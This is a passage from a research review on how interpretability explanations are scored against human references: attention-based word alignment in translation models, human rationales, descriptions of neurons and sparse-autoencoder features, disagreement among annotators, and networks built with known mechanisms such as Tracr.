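Attention looks like an alignment because it gives each new word a probability distribution over the source words, much as the IBM models did. To score it, researchers link each translated word to the source word with the highest weight and calculate the alignment error rate (AER). The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, has several layers with several attention heads each, so researchers usually average the weights across the heads in a layer first.

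Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, doubted that attention works as word alignment. To translate a verb, a model may also need its subject and object, and each source vector already contains information from the whole sentence. They compared attention with the links from fast-align, a simplified version of an early IBM model. In five translation directions between English and German, Czech or Russian, the most attended word matched fast-align's link 72.5 to 78.0% of the time. From German to English, it matched only 14.9% of the time. In their example, the attention links were all off by one word, though the system translated well.

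One possible reason, which *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) presents only as a suspicion, is that the network passes information about a word to the neighbouring positions. If so, the model was using the correct words, and attention pointed to where their information had moved.

### Error rates against human links

Four later papers used the 508 German-English sentence pairs that Vilar and colleagues had annotated.

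Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, tested two recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. The one that fed information from each attention step into the next had an AER of 37%, against 60% for the other, and translated better, with a BLEU score of 27.2 against 23.9.

*On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports much worse results for a six-layer Transformer. The AER of its attention ranged from 54.0% in the fourth layer to 94.0% in the last. Even the best layer did slightly worse than the 53.0% from linking words that often occur together in the training text, which needs no translation model. On Chinese-English, the best layer's AER was 45.2%, much better than co-occurrence (65.7%) but worse than fast-align (36.6%).

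They then tried ablation, removing each source word in turn by replacing its vector with zeros, and linked each translated word to the source word whose removal lowered its probability most. This reduced the AER to 42.8% on German-English and 41.8% on Chinese-English.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used gradients instead. They defined the saliency of a source word with vector *w* for a translated word *y* as

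$$\psi(w, y) = \frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial w} \cdot w$$

which estimates how much the word raises or lowers the probability of *y*. They averaged this over 30 copies of the input with random noise added. They also had a theoretical objection to attention. The decoder calculates the weights before it chooses the next word, so two possible next words that correspond to different source words would get the same explanation.

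In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) returned to attention to explain its errors. The table compares the four papers' results for German-to-English translation.

| Source | Model | Explanation method | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghader and Monz | Recurrent, simpler version | Attention | 60% |
| Ghader and Monz | Recurrent, better version | Attention | 37% |
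| Li and colleagues | Transformer | Attention, best layer | 54.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Transformer | Removing source words | 42.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | Transformer | Attention, last layer | 53.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Transformer | Saliency with noise | 36.4% |
| Ding and colleagues | Convolutional | Saliency with noise | 27.3% |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Transformer | Attention, best layer | 47.7% |

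Comparisons are safer within a paper than between papers. GIZA++ had an AER of 31% in Ghader and Monz's tests, but 21.0% in the two later papers that include it.

### A bad explanation or an unexpected model

An explanation that disagrees with the annotators' links may be wrong about the model, or it may correctly show that the model relies on words people would not link. AER is the same in both cases because it compares the explanation only with those links, not with the model's behaviour.

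Some of the mismatch clearly comes from the explanation methods. Ding and colleagues combined both translation directions of their German-English Transformers and got an AER of 42.3% from attention, 29.0% from saliency with added noise, and 77.4% from the same saliency formula without the noise. The models were identical in all three cases, so none of these figures can measure how the models themselves match words.

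But models also attend to words outside the links. Ghader and Monz found that their better model placed 68% of its attention on the linked words when producing a noun, but only 49% when producing a verb. Much of the rest went to adverbs, auxiliary verbs, subjects and objects. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and how far a verb's attention strayed from the links was only weakly related to how well the model predicted it. Ghader and Monz conclude that the model needs the other words to translate verbs. The results fit that conclusion, but Ghader and Monz didn't test whether changing the attention made the model predict verbs less accurately, and verbs may simply be easier to predict.

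Ferrando and Costa-jussà explain another kind of error in more detail. In their model, 60.6% of the wrong links came from types of error in which attention goes to the full stop or to the marker that ends the source sentence. Neither token carries much information about the next word. But in each of five training runs, the vector *v* for one of these two tokens was close to zero, so attending to that token adds almost nothing to the mixture *c*. The decoder adds *c* to its representation of the translation so far. When *c* is near zero, the decoder continues mainly from the words it has already written, called the prefix.

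One example is a speech that begins "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen", where the German has "liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen" (dear colleagues). The experiment measured how much the probability of each English word varied when a little noise was added to the source words, and then when it was added to the English prefix. "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, and gradients pointed to "ladies". An annotator would link "gentlemen" to something in the German phrase, but the model could largely complete a stock English expression.

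They conclude that attention is a good way to interpret these models even though it aligns words badly. The near-zero vectors are strong evidence that attention to the end of the sentence brings in little from the source. The evidence that the model does this whenever the prefix matters more is weaker, since much of it comes from one sentence. Across the whole test set, the model put most of its attention on the end tokens far more often for prepositions and similar words than for numbers (49% against 7%), as the theory predicts. However, it did so more often for nouns than for articles and other determiners (24% against 9%), although determiners are usually easier to guess from context. Readers need the lengths of the vectors as well as the attention weights, because a heat-map of the weights alone would make the full stop look important.

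### A word that no annotator would link

Li and colleagues analysed a Chinese sentence that their model translated as "Zheng He is a world famous navigator". Chinese has no articles, so the correct alignment leaves "a" without a link. Removing the word for "navigator" affected "a" more than removing any other single Chinese word, so this method wrongly links the two.

They then removed the earlier English words in the same way. For any word *w* in the source or the prefix, the measure is

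$$R(y, w) = P(y \mid \text{context}) - P(y \mid \text{context without } w)$$

The largest drop for "a" came from removing "is". This makes sense because "is" often comes before "a" in English. But a word alignment can only link a Chinese word to an English one, so an explanation method gets no credit for finding that the model relied on "is".

A correct link can also be an incomplete explanation. The second character of the explorer Zheng He's name, 和, usually means "and". A phrase-based system translated it that way, but the neural model correctly wrote "He". Removing source words linked "He" to 和, as an annotator would, but removing prefix words showed that the model had also used the surname "Zheng" to recognise a name. The link would count as fully correct even though it leaves out why the model avoided the usual translation.

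Across the test sets, about 30% of the words depended more on a prefix word than on any source word. For German-English, the ablation method's AER was 65.2% on these words and 33.9% on the others. For Chinese-English, it was 63.3% and 33.0%. Part of the gap arises because these words are harder to align in general. Fast-align doesn't use a prefix to predict words, yet its AER was also 16 to 20 points higher on them.

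### Testing the two readings

When an explanation points to one source word and the annotators link another to the translated word, a researcher can remove each source word separately and measure how far the translated word's probability falls. If only the annotators' word matters, the explanation is wrong. If only the explanation's word matters, the model is using a word that people would not link. If both matter, the explanation and the annotation are both incomplete.

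If neither removal has much effect, the model may be relying on whichever word remains. It might be able to write "gentlemen" from either "ladies" or "Kollegen", so the researcher would have to remove both together. The test must also include the prefix. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) notes that most earlier work on translation models had ignored it.

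By that paper's measure, only 41% of the information in a final encoder vector came from the source word at that position, and the rest came from other words in the sentence. This is another reason for caution about positions inside the network, since attention to the right position is not the same as attention to the right word. Removing a word from the input avoids this problem. Ferrando and colleagues also state that an explanation can be faithful without resembling a human alignment, or resemble one without being faithful.

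*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which shares some authors with the 2019 paper, compared AER with a score that needs no annotators. For each word the translation model predicts, an explanation method selects the most relevant words from the source sentence and the preceding target words. A second network learns to predict the model's choice from the selected words alone. The explanation gets a better score when this network predicts the choice more accurately.

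The comparison covered attention, word removal and two gradient methods on three datasets. The two scores, alignment error rate (AER) and how well the selected words predicted the model's choices, favored the same method in 17 of the 18 pairwise comparisons. The exception was on a large Chinese-English dataset, where attention had the better AER (42.1% against 49.3%) but one of the gradient methods had the better prediction score. Word removal came first on both scores on all three datasets.

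Human links were therefore a fairly good guide to how these four methods ranked. The new score has its own weakness, though, because a selected word can help the second network even if the translation model ignored it. AER also could not assess the 4.7 to 9.2% of translated words that annotators left unlinked. In one example, the English has "as a result of" where the Chinese has no corresponding words.

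### Better scores from less faithful explanations

If AER were a reliable measure of explanations, improving it should make them more accurate, but several improvements work in other ways.

At each step, the decoder takes the previous output word as input and predicts the next one, so a researcher can compare the attention weights with the human links of either word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà reduced the AER from 47.7% to 29.8% by using the previous word instead of the next one and switching to the layer that worked best for it. But those weights mainly show which source words resemble the previous word, and reveal less about why the model predicted the next one. Ferrando and Costa-jussà therefore used the next-word version for their analysis, despite its higher AER.

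They also tried ignoring all attention to the end tokens, which reduced the AER for the next word to 39.3%. This shows which source words received the most attention after the end tokens. But they say the model reduces the influence of the source by attending to the end tokens, so the version with the better score leaves out part of what the model does.

Because annotators prefer to link equivalents, their alignments can also penalize a method for reporting real influences. In one of Ding and colleagues' German-English examples, the source contains "nur" (only), which the reference translation leaves out. An older gradient method that ignores whether an influence is positive or negative gives "nur" a high score for "should". Ding and colleagues' signed version shows that "nur" made "should" much less likely, so they don't link the two. Omitting the link is right for an alignment, but an explanation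 of what affected the prediction needs to include "nur".

In *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019) added an extra attention layer to the network. This gave a lower AER than the 50.9% they got from averaged attention with both directions combined. Ferrando and Costa-jussà object that methods with newly trained parts are less useful for interpreting the original model.

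The 2019 study by Li and colleagues supports this objection. They trained an add-on to reproduce fast-align's links from the translation model's internal vectors. On Chinese-English reference translations, the add-on had a better AER than word removal, 38.9% against 41.8%. They then had people align 200 of the model's own translations. On these, word removal did better, with an AER of 20.4%, against 25.2% for fast-align and 29.8% for the add-on. They warn that the add-on picks up fast-align's tendencies and can mislead anyone who uses it to understand the model.

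This result also suggests that standard references make explanations look worse than they are. People wrote the translations in these references, so researchers have to force the model to produce words it might never have generated on its own, then identify which source words led to them. References for the model's own output would avoid this problem, but they require new annotation for every model.

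### The case for human links

Human alignment links are still relevant to how a model works. A model can't reliably translate "Hund" as "dog" and "Katze" as "cat" unless its output depends on which of the two words is in the source. An explanation that gives no weight to "Hund" in a sentence where nothing else suggests a dog is incomplete.

Li and colleagues' 2019 results fit this argument. They counted the model's most probable next word as wrong if it didn't match the reference translation. On German-English, the model was wrong for 23.6% of the words that word removal had linked correctly and 35.6% of those it had linked incorrectly. The figures for Chinese-English were 34.9% and 49.2%. The difference was larger for words that depended mainly on the source. In one Chinese headline, the model left out "faces" (as in "faces challenge"), which word removal had linked to the politician's name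 instead of the Chinese verb.

They think wrong alignments may cause translation errors, but hard words could cause both. Even when the link was wrong, the model correctly predicted 64% of the German-English words and 51% of the Chinese-English ones. A wrong link is therefore a reason to look more closely at a word, but it doesn't prove that the model misunderstood it.

The argument also works only for names, numbers and nouns that the model can't guess from context, not for "a" or for the end of "ladies and gentlemen". It shows that the output must depend on the linked source word, possibly through an earlier word of the translation or a vector at another position, but it doesn't show that other source words have no effect. If a method may choose only one source word for a verb and chooses the verb's subject, AER counts that as an error, even if the subject had the larger effect.

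I think human alignment links are useful for checking whether an explanation has found the source of a content word, but they don't measure the whole explanation well. Ding and colleagues are stricter than I am. They could not separate the model's errors from their method's errors or from ambiguity in the links, and they advise researchers to consider simpler tests with clear answers, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject.

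Some work still uses agreement with alignments as a sign of explainability. *Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) compares attention with links from a statistical aligner and calls closer matches more "human-like", though it adds that a close match doesn't guarantee a good translation.

### Alignments from large language models

A large language model usually has no separate encoder and decoder. The instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and attention can go to any part of it. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examined attention heads whose deactivation harms translation. Some attend mainly to words of the source sentence, as an alignment would suggest. Others attend to the name of a language, such as "English", or to a colon in the prompt. No annotator would link a translated word to these,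 but the model needs information about which language to write in. Ablation identified this second group of heads, which a comparison with human links would probably have missed.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a system that uses Google's Gemma model to translate speech while the speaker is still talking. The system decides when to wait for more speech by tracking which source words Gemma attends to. To choose which attention heads to track, its developers had another language model, GPT-5-mini, link the corresponding words in some translated text, then kept the eight heads for each language pair that agreed best with those links. In a small diagnostic sample, only 17% of the attention went to the source, while 81% went to other parts of the prompt. The system ignores that 81%, which is reasonable for deciding when to wait, but an explanation of the translation that did the same would leave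 out most of the attention.

Language models are starting to replace human annotators. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used model-made alignments to find heads and checked whether the choice of aligner mattered. Two aligners led to the same top 50 heads for English and shared 48 of the top 50 for Chinese, though this agreement can't rule out mistakes that both aligners make. A person also checked 50 English-Chinese examples and found cases where the aligner had linked text that should have had no link.

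The quality of model-made links depends on the languages and the length of the text. Wastl and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini one example and asked it to align sentences in six language pairs. Its AER was 18% for Latin-Greek and 19% for English-French, but 40% for English-Chinese and 63% for English-Japanese. On whole documents, its AER was above 93% for every pair. Other models and prompts may do better. Wastl and colleagues also cite work in which language models became competitive after training on aligned text. But anyone who uses model-made links to choose attention heads should first compare a sample with human links in the same languages.

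## Human rationales and feature descriptions as references for interpretability

Some researchers have scored explanations against word alignments, which people had drawn for another purpose. Others have asked people to write references specifically for explanations: rationales, which mark the words that justify a decision, and feature descriptions, which identify what activates a neuron or a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. As with alignments, the value of these references depends on who wrote them, how much the writers agreed and how their disagreements were handled.

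### Marking the reasons for a decision

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven English datasets in which people marked the text that supports an answer. The tasks include judging whether a film review is positive and whether a treatment had an effect in a clinical trial. In several datasets, annotators had marked only enough text to justify the answer, so scoring could penalise a method for pointing to other good evidence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets.

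Under the new instructions to mark exhaustively, rationales covered 19.10% of the text in the film reviews, up from 7.45%, and 4.47% of the text in the clinical trial reports, up from 1.38%. The samples were not the same size, which may explain some of the change. Still, a method that marks 13% of a film review would look as if it marked too much when compared with the original rationales, and too little when compared with the exhaustive ones.

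Two fluent English speakers marked the film reviews, taking about five minutes for each, and three crowd workers marked each Wikipedia passage. Four medical professionals marked the trial reports, but only one read each report. DeYoung and colleagues expected experts to agree but did not check. The table gives the agreement on the other six datasets.

| Task | Comparison | Documents | Kappa | F-measure |
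|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions about Wikipedia | Each annotator with the majority | 199 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | Each annotator with the majority | 96 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Sentence pairs | Each annotator with the majority | 9,807 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Fact checking | Research team with existing rationales | 24 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | Research team with existing rationales | 99 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
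| Commonsense questions | Research team with existing rationales | 100 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The first three rows overstate how much two people agree, because each annotator's own answers count towards the majority. Suppose three people each mark four words of a review. All three mark "dull" and "tedious", and each pair also shares one word that the third person leaves out. Any two of them share three words, so their agreement is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The majority's rationale contains all five marked words, so each person's agreement with it is 2 × 4 / (4 + 5) = 0.89.

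The film reviews had only two annotators, so a word presumably entered the majority's rationale only if both had marked it. That would explain why their average recall against that rationale was 0.99. Och and Ney's merging rule likewise kept only the Sure links that both annotators had marked. Average precision was 0.69, and direct agreement between the two annotators can't have been much higher, although the table gives an F-measure of 0.80.

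### Several acceptable rationales

A text can contain several good reasons for the same answer. For example, a review quoted by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) in *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* praises a film's "fresh dialogue, energetic music, and good-natured spunk". Their benchmark therefore allows several rationales per text. Each should be enough for a person to reach the answer and contain no unnecessary words, and together they should cover all the evidence. The benchmark has English and Chinese texts for three tasks: judging sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and finding an answer in a passage.

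For each task, two language students marked the rationales and three experienced annotators rated them. To pass, a rationale needed the top rating for sufficiency from all three annotators and nearly the top ratings for the other two requirements. The students revised any that failed, and the team discarded those that still failed after three rounds. This process should catch many mistakes, but Wang and colleagues do not report how often two students working alone marked the same words. The team also probably discarded the texts people disagreed about most.

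Scoring uses whichever rationale best matches the method's output. Suppose the annotators made each of the three phrases in the film review a separate two-word rationale. A method that marks only "fresh dialogue" scores 1. A method that marks all three phrases scores 0.5, even if the model used all six words, because each rationale contains only two of them. A method that marks one word from each phrase, "fresh", "energetic" and "spunk", scores 0.4.

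The best-match rule avoids the flaw that Lambert and Castell found in Possible links, where pieces of different answers could add up to a perfect score. But a method can still score higher by leaving evidence out, as it can under the alignment error rate. Wang and colleagues limited this by having every method mark a fixed share of the text, about 20% for English sentiment. At that share, a method would mark four words of this review, so it could not score above 0.67.

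### What agreement with people can show

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that comparing explanations with human gold labels measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, partly because researchers need to explain a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Wang and colleagues gave annotators the correct answer and had them mark the words that support it. If a model calls a negative review positive, those words can't explain the mistake. A faithful explanation would point to whatever misled the model, so it would score low against the annotators' labels. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is an aim of the person explaining rather than a property of the explanation, since people also explain things to persuade. It treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

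DeYoung and colleagues did not rely on human agreement alone. They also measured how removing the marked words affects the model:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Here *m*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives its answer given the whole text *x*, and *r* is the rationale. If the rationale contains what the model needed, removing it should lower the probability a lot, and keeping only the rationale should lower it very little.

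They compared attention, gradients and LIME, which repeatedly removes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the answer. Attention's rankings agreed best with the human-marked words on five of the seven datasets, but it had the lowest comprehensiveness on all seven. On film reviews, attention's agreement score was 0.42 and LIME's was 0.28, yet removing LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by 0.19, compared with 0.13 for attention's. The comparison may favour LIME, because it chooses words by the same kind of removal that comprehensiveness measures. However, gradients, which do not remove words, also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on every dataset.

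Another test used models with two parts, one that selects snippets and another that classifies the text from those snippets alone. On film reviews, a version trained without human rationales classified well, with an F-measure of 0.92, but its snippets scored only 0.01 for overlap with the human ones. Training on human rationales raised the overlap score to 0.12 and left classification about the same. In both versions, the second part read only the selected snippets, so they show what it read despite the low overlap. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn against treating a model's design as proof of faithfulness, and the snippets don't explain why the first part selected them.

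The strongest evidence in favour of human rationales comes from tests in which models read only the rationale. Wang and colleagues ran such tests with three models on three tasks in two languages. The models performed better with the rationale alone than with the full text in 12 of the 18 comparisons, and the largest drop was 4.8 percentage points. The words the annotators chose contain enough information for models as well as people, so an explanation that ignores all of them is worth checking.

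A model that can answer from the rationale may still use other words when it has the full text. After Wang and colleagues removed the human rationales from the English sentiment texts, their largest model still got 74% right. Removing the rationales lowered its confidence by 0.23, compared with 0.51 for the words selected by LIME and only 0.10 for those selected by attention. The human rationales included words that mattered to the model but missed others.

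Human rationales are more useful for judging models than for judging explanation methods. If other tests have shown that an explanation is faithful, a mismatch with the human rationale suggests that the model reached its answer for reasons a person would not accept. Without those tests, the mismatch is as hard to interpret as a mismatch with a word alignment.

### Describing neurons and features

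Feature descriptions have an advantage over both rationales and word alignments, because researchers can record exactly how active a feature is on any text. One language model writes a description, and a second usually uses it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. The description is then scored by how well the predicted activity matches the recorded activity. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this method to images by captioning each patch of a picture. Their scores did not correlate with the standard measures of SAE quality, and those measures did not correlate with each other.

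People can take over any of these steps, or rate the finished description. In many studies, raters see the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this ignores weaker activity and images that fit the description but don't activate the neuron. They asked crowd workers which images contained the thing described, then calculated how well the answers correlated with the neuron's activity across all the images.

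The workers were wrong 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as lizards. This matters a lot for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, workers with that error rate would wrongly report lizards in about 130 of the other 999.

How researchers merge the ratings therefore matters too. Oikarinen and colleagues compared averages and majority votes with Bayes' rule, which also considers how likely the concept was to appear in the image. If two raters both report a lizard, the probability that one is there is

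$$\frac{(1-\eta)^2\,\beta}{(1-\eta)^2\,\beta + \eta^2(1-\beta)}$$

where η is the error rate and β is the probability before anyone looked. With an error rate of 13% and a β of 1% for every image, the result is 0.31. If an image model had already put the probability at 50% for this image, the result would be 0.98. A majority vote would count the lizard as present in both cases.

In tests with known answers, taking β from the image model SigLIP gave the most accurate results for the money. On one network, it also swapped the second- and third-ranked of five description methods, but the gap between them was within the margin of error. SigLIP had helped to write the top-ranked descriptions, which resembles the bias Melamed wanted to keep out of Blinker. Those descriptions also ranked first when β was 1% for every image, so the shared model can't fully explain their lead.

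Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did not use descriptions. They showed raters four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked which was the odd one out. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell the difference, even without being able to put it into words. The human raters, who were the researchers themselves, found the odd passage 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. They found it 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the feature's strongest activations.

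### Agreement between people and model judges

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to rate, so researchers usually use a language model as the judge and compare its ratings with people's on a sample. Four studies from 2026 report such comparisons.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes what activates a feature, what the model becomes more likely to write when researchers amplify it, and how the two are related. In one example, a feature responds to "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". Two researchers rated the explanations of 40 features and labelled the relation between each feature's input and output as the same meaning, a shift in meaning or no clear connection. For *Many Are My Names* (2026), two people read 191 model-written texts and judged whether each showed the effect a model judge had described.

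*C²R* (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini could stand in for human raters by having people repeat the whole procedure of describing 30 features and predicting their activity. For *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and a language model each decided which of 723 candidate features were valid. The psychologists resolved their disagreements through discussion before their decisions were compared with the model's.

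| Study | What the raters judged | Two people | Model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether an explanation is good enough | 92.5%, kappa 0.83 | 95.0% and 92.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | Type of connection | 70.0%, kappa 0.58 | – |
| *Many Are My Names* | Whether an effect is present | 93%, kappa 0.85 | 92% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Odd passage out | correlation 0.87 | correlation 0.86 and 0.69 |
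| *C²R* | Where a feature is active | – | 97.3%, correlation 0.74 |
| *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* | Whether a feature is valid | – | 70% |

The highest agreement rates between people come from yes/no questions about text that a model had already written. Answering these questions is easier than writing a description, and seeing the model's text may lead raters to accept its wording. These rates don't measure how often two people working alone would describe a feature the same way.

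The two researchers in Liu and colleagues' paper agreed much less on the type of connection, which depends on when two meanings count as the same. One of the paper's main findings is that 70.7% of features with reliable descriptions do not keep the same meaning from input to output. This figure was calculated from connection labels assigned by a language model. Since two experts gave different labels to 12 of 40 features, the figure could change noticeably with a different judge, although disagreements between "shift" and "no clear connection" would not affect it.

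High percent agreement can hide important disagreements. The 70% agreement in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, calculated from its counts, comes mostly from features that the model and the psychologists both rejected. The model kept 286 features and the psychologists kept 138, with 103 in common. The psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features the model kept, and kappa is only about 0.31.

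GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as people 97.3% of the time in the *C²R* study, but the correlation between their feature scores was 0.74. Each person made 15 predictions for each of 30 features, so one different answer can change a feature's score by nearly 7 percentage points. If most features score close to the top, a few such changes can reorder them.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested whether a model judge could replace individual annotators. For each of 100 features, three graduate students and the model chose which of three sets of texts matched a description. The model did well enough to replace each student, though the test included an allowance of 0.15 in its favor.

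Models can also agree with each other because they share tendencies that people lack. In Paulo and Belrose's study, the scores of the four larger models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with each other and at 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores. Shared tendencies may explain the difference, but people also did far fewer tests per feature, which makes their scores noisier and lowers the correlation with the models' scores.

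### Whether to keep every annotator's answer

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers should stop merging annotations into a single truth. Annotators disagree because they have different backgrounds and opinions, because the material is ambiguous, and because the same person may answer differently at another time. In a task such as recognising hate speech, differences of opinion are part of what researchers want to learn about. Basile and colleagues also reject evaluating systems only on cases where people agree, because this hides how difficult the task is.

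One of the methods they recommend compares a system's probabilities *q* with the shares *p* of annotators who chose each answer, using cross-entropy:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

Suppose six of ten readers find a post hateful. Under cross-entropy against the readers' answers, where lower is better, a system that gives "hateful" a probability of 60% scores 0.67, and one that gives it 99% scores 1.85. If researchers had merged the answers by majority vote, the second system would have scored better.

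Basile and colleagues report that systems designed to handle disagreement nearly always had the best cross-entropy in a 2021 contest. This is weak support for their argument, because cross-entropy measures how well a system reproduces the annotators' disagreement. Their better argument is that merging annotators' labels into one discards information, as merging their word alignments also does.

That argument applies well to rationales. Two readers who mark different words in a film review may both be right about what makes it negative. Keeping the two sets of marked words separate lets researchers check whether an explanation matches either one.

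Using the split among raters as the target works less well for mechanisms. Whether a feature is active on passages about cats does not depend on a rater's background or opinions. If six of ten raters think it is, a target of 60% rewards a judge for sharing their uncertainty, even though a researcher could check by running the network on some of those passages. When raters disagree about a mechanism, they usually don't have enough evidence. Their disagreement is still worth recording because it can show which experiment to run next.

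Experiments on the network can't settle some questions about a feature, such as whether "cat" and "cute" express the same concept. Disagreement over Liu and colleagues' labels may therefore reflect real differences in how people understand the words. But when a crowd worker sees a lizard where there is none, the answer is a mistake, even if it is kept in the data.

### One feature, two levels of generality

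Suppose two raters see ten passages about dogs that all activate a feature. One describes the feature as "dogs" and the other as "pets". We can score other descriptions against theirs by treating each description as the set of animals it covers, out of eight kinds. "Dogs" covers one kind, "pets" covers dogs, cats, rabbits and goldfish, and "animals" covers all eight.

The table gives the balanced F-measure of four descriptions. In the first two columns of scores, only one rater's answer counts as correct. In the third, dogs are a required answer, like a Sure link, and the other pets are permitted answers, like Possible links. The last column uses Wang and colleagues' best-match rule.

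| Description | Only "dogs" is right | Only "pets" is right | Dogs required, other pets permitted | Best match with either rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pets | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dogs and goldfish | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Animals | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If only one answer counts as right, the choice of rater determines whether "dogs" or "pets" scores higher. Scoring with required and permitted answers gives both full marks, but it also gives full marks to "dogs and goldfish", which neither rater wrote. The best-match rule fixes that. But we can't tell from any of these scores which rater is right, because all ten passages fit both descriptions.

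New passages can. Liu and colleagues score a description by the share of passages it covers that activate the feature (Act) and the share of similar passages outside it that don't (Bnd):

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Act} \cdot \text{Bnd}}{\text{Act} + \text{Bnd}}$$

If the feature responds only to dogs, the description "dogs" scores 1 and "pets" scores 0.40, because only a quarter of the passages about pets activate the feature when the four kinds of pet appear equally often. If the feature responds to all four kinds, "pets" scores 1, and "dogs" scores 0 if the similar passages are all about other pets, because those passages also activate the feature.

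A feature might also respond strongly to dogs and weakly to other pets. Each rater would then be partly right, and the better-scoring description would depend on the threshold for counting the feature as active. A more useful reference would record how strongly the feature responds to each kind of animal, and use permitted answers only for differences in wording, such as "dogs" and "canines".

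## Models whose mechanism is known by construction, and behaviours with several valid circuits

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators, who may disagree, by building the task or the network themselves, because the right explanation then follows from the design. They have designed tasks that depend on one particular sentence, compiled programs into a network's weights, and trained networks to contain a chosen circuit. But the network must work as its builders intended, and a method that recovers the known explanation may still fail on networks whose mechanism nobody designed.

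### A task that depends on one sentence

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) turns reading comprehension into a yes/no task in which a model decides whether a passage contains the answer to a question. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and only one sentence names Paris as the capital, deleting that sentence changes the correct response from yes to no. A model that gets such cases right should therefore depend on that sentence more than on any other, and the reading comprehension datasets already record where it is.

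The reference is the whole sentence because a model can't determine from the word "Paris" alone that the passage answers the question. Rychener and colleagues used only passages in which the model correctly found an answer, so the reference doesn't need to cover the model's mistakes.

They checked the reference on two models, using passages from Wikipedia. Removing the sentence containing the answer lowered the first model's average probability of "yes" by 0.70, while removing everything else lowered it by only 0.04. For the second model, a classifier, the drops were 0.62 and 0.03. But each removal changed the classifier's probability by either 0 or 1, so it still output "yes" for about 38% of the passages without the answer. The sentence may not have been necessary in those cases.

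The table gives the share of passages in which each explanation method ranked the right sentence first. SHAP, like LIME, works by removing random words.

| Method | First model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 91% | 75% |
| Gradients averaged over noisy copies | 91% | 61% |
| LIME, 100 samples | 70% | 58% |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 66% | 55% |
| Random order | 25% | 25% |

Gradients did best, but the comparison put LIME at a disadvantage. LIME uses 5,000 samples by default, more than Rychener and colleagues could run, and raising the number from 10 to 100 improved its result on the first model from 38% to 70%. Every method did worse on the classifier, for which the reference is less reliable, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct reports of what the classifier used.

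### Programs compiled into weights

A finer test needs a network whose internal steps are known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Some operations change each position of a text separately, as MLP layers do, and others collect information from several positions, as attention heads do.

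One program gives, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the input x a c x, the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program first marks each letter as x or not (1, 0, 0, 1), then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph that runs from the letters to the marks to the averages.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
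3. It builds a piece of network for each operation, here an MLP for the marks and an attention head for the averages.
4. It assigns the pieces to layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the shared memory that all layers read from and write to.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The finished network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the averages. An explanation of this network is right if it identifies those two variables and the two components that compute them.

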